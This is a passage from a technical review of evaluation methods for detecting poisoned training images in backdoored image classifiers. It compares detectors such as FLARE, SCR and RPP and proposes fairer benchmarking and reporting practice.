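The original tests poisoned 10% of the data and the rerun between 1% and 5%, which probably explains part of the drop. But in the rerun, FLARE detected all the label-consistent images at 1% and almost none of the WaNet or SSBA images at 5%. It detected at least 88% of the poison in five attacks and at most 7% in the other seven, which fits its all-or-nothing split of the dataset. A small change in training could therefore have a large effect. Hou and colleagues saw something similar in an untargeted BadNets test,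 where replacing ResNet-18 with VGG-19 raised FLARE's FPR from zero to 9.9%, about the size of one class.

### What 183 papers tested

Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), reviewed how researchers evaluate backdoor defences. They collected 183 papers from 2018 to 2025, nearly all from nine leading security and AI conferences, and recorded by hand what each one assumed and tested. The review covers all kinds of defence, and nearly 60% of those defences work on a trained model, so its figures describe the wider field better than they describe detectors of poisoned examples.

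The most common poisoning ratios were 1% and 5%. Only about 5% of the papers tested a ratio of 0.5%, and 10% tested a ratio of 20%. CIFAR-10 was the most common dataset, while ImageNet-1K, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, appeared in about 20% of the papers. According to the introduction, over 73% of defences were tested on CIFAR-10 or MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The conclusion says 73% were tested only on those two, which is less plausible because most papers used three datasets.

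About 65% of the papers from AI conferences and 80% of those from security conferences reported attack success rate (ASR). Fewer than half reported clean accuracy, and only about 5% reported running time. About 58% included a test against an attacker who knew about the defence. Most authors chose their hyperparameters (settings fixed before running a method) by experiment, without a clear rule for setting them on unfamiliar data.

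Abad and colleagues ran more than 3,000 experiments, which took over 170 days of computing time. They left 15 defences at their default settings and varied the attack, poisoning ratio, network and dataset. On CIFAR-100, the average attack success rate (ASR) after applying the spectral signatures defence rose from 41% at a poisoning ratio of 0.5% to 95% at 20%. When they repeated one BadNets test ten times, the ASR varied widely for more than half of the defences.

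Under the proposed standard, researchers should publish their code and test on datasets of different difficulty, several families of network, and both old and new attacks. They should also give each defence the same tuning effort, repeat their experiments, report running time, include results without an attack, and test against an attacker who knows about the defence. A shared list of baseline results would save researchers from rerunning the same experiments.

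In 2020, Arp and colleagues had already warned against using test data to choose settings, in their list of pitfalls for machine learning in security research. BackdoorBench later provided a common framework for comparing defences, though Abad and colleagues count only 12 defences in it.

In their new standard, Abad and colleagues assume that every defender has a trusted clean set, both to measure accuracy and to help recognise anomalies. This is an important gap for methods that use no clean data, because a study could follow all the recommendations and still rank a reference-free detector against one that has thousands of images certified as clean.

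### Group detectors by what they receive

A fair comparison should divide detectors into at least three groups according to the information they receive. The first group receives only the suspect dataset. The second also receives a clean reference set of a fixed size. The third, an oracle group, receives the true poisoning ratio or similar facts. Differences within a group reflect the methods, while differences between groups also reflect the value of the extra information.

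Detectors should be grouped by the information they receive in the test, even if their algorithms could run with less. For example, SPECTRE and FLARE belong in different groups in Yang and colleagues' tests. Yang and colleagues mark both as needing no clean images, but they give SPECTRE the target class and the number of poisoned images, and they give FLARE neither.

Every method that uses a reference set should get the same images. Pan and colleagues gave the same 1,000 images to each method that could use them. Evaluators should report the set's size both in total and per class, since the same number per class makes a much larger set when there are many classes. Repeating the comparison with several randomly drawn sets would show whether a good result depended on a lucky draw.

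A comparison can also inadvertently give clean data to methods in the reference-free group. Telltale, for instance, uses the loss on held-out data to determine when a model has finished learning. In this group, the held-out data must come from the suspect dataset, with any poisoned examples left in.

### Choose the settings on other attacks

Tuning a method on labelled poisoned data uses information that a defender lacks. This applies to choosing a network layer or score direction as well as to numerical settings. A researcher might try ten layers, test both high and low scores as signs of poisoning, and publish the best result. Even if the scores were pure noise and independent across layers, the best AUROC would average about 0.61 in a test with 25 poisoned images.

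Real examples are often milder. Lin and colleagues compared two error levels for RPP and kept the lower one because the higher one mostly added false positives. RPP also worked well in their tests at noise levels from 0.1 to 3.0 on CIFAR-10, but only from 0.2 to 1.2 on SVHN, a dataset of house-number images. Their usual level of 1.0 is within both ranges, so this choice probably did little harm. But a defender with a new dataset couldn't check which noise levels work.

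A safer method is to divide the attacks before tuning starts. Researchers can use a few of them, perhaps one patch, one blended pattern and one clean-label attack, to choose each detector's settings, layer and score direction. They then freeze those choices and run the detectors on different attacks. Moving the BadNets square to another corner doesn't count as a different attack. If only a few attacks are available, researchers can rotate which family they hold back.

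Running every detector at its default settings avoids new tuning but keeps any tuning its developers did, possibly on BadNets, which appears in most comparisons. The test attacks should therefore include some that are newer than the detector. Defaults can also be unfair to a method. In experiments by Abad and colleagues, models averaged 12.6% accuracy on CIFAR-100 with META-SIFT at its default settings and no poison in the data. META-SIFT is designed to select a small clean set, so this result is weak evidence of how well it does that.

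### Change one thing at a time

Many comparisons change the dataset and the poisoning ratio together, so it is impossible to tell which one affected the results. Testing every combination takes a lot of compute. Eight attacks at five ratios on three datasets, with ten repeats of each combination, would need 1,200 poisoned training runs.

A smaller design starts from one base setting, such as CIFAR-10 with 1% poison, and adds four other ratios on CIFAR-10 and two other datasets at the base ratio. This reduces the number of settings from 15 to seven, which require 560 runs. This design could miss a failure that occurs only at a high ratio on a dataset with many classes, so one or two such combinations are worth adding.

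At a poisoning ratio of 1%, poisoned images make up 9% of the target class on CIFAR-10 and 50% on CIFAR-100. Planting only 50 poisoned images on CIFAR-100 would bring the share back to 9% but lower the ratio to 0.1%. Running both versions on CIFAR-100 would separate the effect of the target class's poisoned share from the effect of the dataset.

Clean-label attacks can't cover the full range of poisoning ratios. As Abad and colleagues point out, poisoning an entire class of CIFAR-100 alters only 1% of the dataset. An average across attacks at a 5% ratio would therefore include only dirty-label attacks, and the ranking of methods could change for that reason alone.

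### Check that each attack works

Before running any detector, the evaluator should train a model on the poisoned data and measure its ASR and clean accuracy. If a detector finds nothing, the reason may be that the model never learned the backdoor. Yang and colleagues required an ASR above 80% in their main comparison, and Lin and colleagues required more than 90%. In the original ASSET test, Sleeper Agent had an ASR of 76.7%, which is below both thresholds.

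Excluding tests in which the backdoor attack is weak favours detectors that depend on a strongly learned trigger. It also hides how those detectors perform on attacks that might work better with another network or a longer training run. The evaluator can instead set a threshold for attack success in advance and report the attacks that fall below it in a separate table.

Clean accuracy can expose a different problem, which is an attack that leaves the target class with no normal examples. Confusion training found all the label-consistent images in the tests by Pan and colleagues and Yang and colleagues, but none in those by Hou and colleagues, where the backdoored model's clean accuracy was 84.2%, compared with 94.2% for a clean model. That ten-point loss is about what a model would lose by failing on one class out of ten. At the 10% poisoning ratio Hou and colleagues stated, the attack would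 have altered all 5,000 images of the target class. The other two teams altered a tenth of the class.

### Clean datasets and informed attackers

Every detector should also run on the unpoisoned version of each dataset, because its false positive rate can change greatly when there is no poison. In the CIFAR-10 tests by Hou and colleagues, MSPC flagged 8.6% to 18.6% of the clean images when poison was present, but only 0.45% when there was none. Confusion training showed the opposite pattern on Tiny ImageNet, flagging 18.7% of the unpoisoned dataset but 0.7% of the clean images in the BadNets test.

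The evaluation should also test an attacker who knows the detector and designs the poison to lower its scores. The evaluator has to freeze the detector first, decide what the attacker can do, and confirm that the new attack still works. In Lin and colleagues' test, the attacker knew RPP's scoring rule and could choose the poison, but could not alter the training process or the clean reference images. On balanced CIFAR-10, RPP still found 99.7% of the poison in one such attack and 90.0% in another.

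Those figures don't show that RPP is more robust than ASSET, which found 60.6% of the poison in an attack designed against it. The attackers had different targets and may not have tried equally hard. Researchers could at least allow the same computing time and number of attempts against each detector, and publish the failed attempts.

### Repeat with the same poisoned datasets

A new random seed should change which images the attacker poisons, how the model trains and which clean images the defender receives. The evaluator should run all detectors on the same poisoned datasets, so that an unusually easy dataset helps all of them. The evaluator can then calculate the difference between two detectors' scores in each run and report the average and spread of those differences.

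Ten runs are much more likely than three to reveal occasional failures. Publishing each example's score and the list of poisoned examples would let other researchers calculate measures that the original paper left out. These files would also make the conflict over STRIP much easier to settle.

### Choosing a detector without labels

Even after a perfect comparison, a defender with a suspect dataset must still choose among several plausible detectors. Research on unsupervised outlier model selection studies the general problem of choosing an anomaly detector and its settings without labelled anomalies. One approach is to evaluate each detector from its own output, for instance by how well it agrees with the others. Another is to learn from older, labelled datasets which detectors tend to suit which kind of data.

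Agreement among detectors is a poor guide if most of them share a mistaken assumption. In the Narcissus test by Pan and colleagues, a defender who trusted the majority would probably have rejected ASSET's list, the only useful one.

Learning from labelled attacks works only if the real attack resembles them. A defender could plant some BadNets images in a copy of the dataset and keep whichever detector finds the most. In the CIFAR-10 results from Yang and colleagues, PSBD found all the BadNets images and Beatrix found 62.4%, so the defender would choose PSBD. If the real attack were SIG, PSBD would find 2.6% of the poisoned images, while Beatrix would have found 99.4%.

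Another option is to remove everything that either detector flags. On CIFAR-10, this would catch at least 89.6% of the poison in each of the twelve attacks, at an average FPR between 20% and 24%, which could suit a defender with data to spare. But a defender would need the labelled results to know that this pair works well there. On Tiny ImageNet, it would catch at most about 10% of the Adaptive-Blend and WaNet images, and less than 1% of the BAAT images.

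A defender without labels can rule out some detectors, such as one that flags half the dataset, but cannot reliably identify the best one. Good results across many kinds of attack are a safer basis for choosing a detector than any measurement on the suspect dataset.

### Averages, worst cases and ranks

The choice of summary statistic can also change which detector comes out best. SCR has the best average, median and worst case in the CIFAR-10 comparison from Yang and colleagues, so the table leaves it out and compares five older detectors over the twelve attacks. The last column uses the five detectors' TPR ranks on each attack, where 1 is best.

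| Detector | Average TPR | Median TPR | Worst TPR | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPECTRE | 86.0% | 95.0% | 37.5% | 3.0 |
| SAM-Beatrix | 83.2% | 87.8% | 63.7% | 3.1 |
| Beatrix | 81.2% | 92.1% | 40.8% | 3.3 |
| Confusion training | 80.3% | 97.5% | 0% | 2.9 |
| PSBD | 74.1% | 96.3% | 0.2% | 2.8 |

SPECTRE has the best average, confusion training has the best median, SAM-Beatrix has the best worst case, and PSBD has the best average rank. These summaries don't account for PSBD's average FPR of 19.9% or SPECTRE's oracle information.

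A lead of 0.2 points counts the same as a lead of 90 in a ranking, and ranks can change when someone adds another detector. An average depends on the mix of attacks, so including four variants of BadNets would count it four times. The worst case is the most relevant to a defender, because the attacker chooses the attack. But adding attacks can only worsen that result or leave it unchanged, so it is comparable only between detectors tested on the same attacks. A good report would give the result for every attack, then a separate average for each attack family and the worst case.

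Consistency is not enough on its own. Abad and colleagues measure it by how far a defence's ASR on each dataset differs from its mean over all datasets:

$$\text{MADS} = \frac{1}{E\,|D|}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\sum_{i=1}^{|D|}\left|\text{ASR}_{e,i} - \overline{\text{ASR}}_e\right|$$

where $E$ is the number of experiments, $|D|$ is the number of datasets and $\overline{\text{ASR}}_e$ is the mean for experiment $e$. Three defences had values near zero, which looks excellent. However, two of them reduced accuracy on ImageNet-1K to almost nothing, and the third failed on that dataset completely. A model that has stopped working can have a very consistent ASR.

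### Is a ban on clean data too strict?

Many defenders can get a few trusted examples. Lin and colleagues cut RPP's clean set from 1,000 images to 100 with almost no effect on its true positive rate. A factory that trains a model on purchased photographs could easily take 100 of its own. A comparison limited to reference-free methods would leave out some of the best options for these defenders.

A fair comparison should include methods that use clean data but report their results separately. Some defenders, like the autism researchers with their home videos, can't build a clean set they trust, so they need to know how well a detector works without one. Defenders who can build one need to know how much it would improve detection.

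Current results don't answer the second question. In the main comparison by Yang and colleagues, FLARE was the only detector that received neither clean images nor information about the poison. On CIFAR-10, SCR averaged 99.7% with 300 clean images, while FLARE averaged 41.3% without any. But SCAn averaged only 40.0% with the same 300 images, so the method clearly matters as well as the data.

A more useful test would compare methods using zero, one, ten and 100 clean reference images per class to find the size at which the best method with clean data overtakes the best one without. Repeating the test with one poisoned image in the reference set would show how much that advantage depends on the set being entirely clean.

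### A short reporting table

The example below uses results from Yang and colleagues for SCR against BadNets on CIFAR-10.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Information received | 30 labelled clean images per class, 300 in total |
| Settings | Class threshold 10, significance level 0.01, last stage of ResNet-18, the same for every attack |
| Attack | Dirty-label, one target class |
| Amount of poison | 500 images: 1% of the dataset, 9% of the target class |
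| ASR without a defence | Above 80% |
| Number of runs and spread | Ten runs, mean only |
| Ranking of the whole dataset | None, because SCR scores images only in suspicious classes |
| Result at the detector's own cutoff | TPR 98.2%, FPR 1.02%, precision 49% |
| Poisoned images missed | 9 |
| False positives on unpoisoned data | None |
| Worst results over all twelve attacks | TPR 98.2% (BadNets), FPR 5.9% (TaCT) |
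| ASR after removal and retraining | 0.5% on average over the attacks, compared with 1.1% for the oracle |

The entry for runs and spread is the weakest. Yang and colleagues describe the variation between runs as small but leave it out of their main results. Without knowing how large it is, someone who reran SCR and found 96% of the poison couldn't tell whether the difference from the published result was ordinary variation or another conflict between studies.
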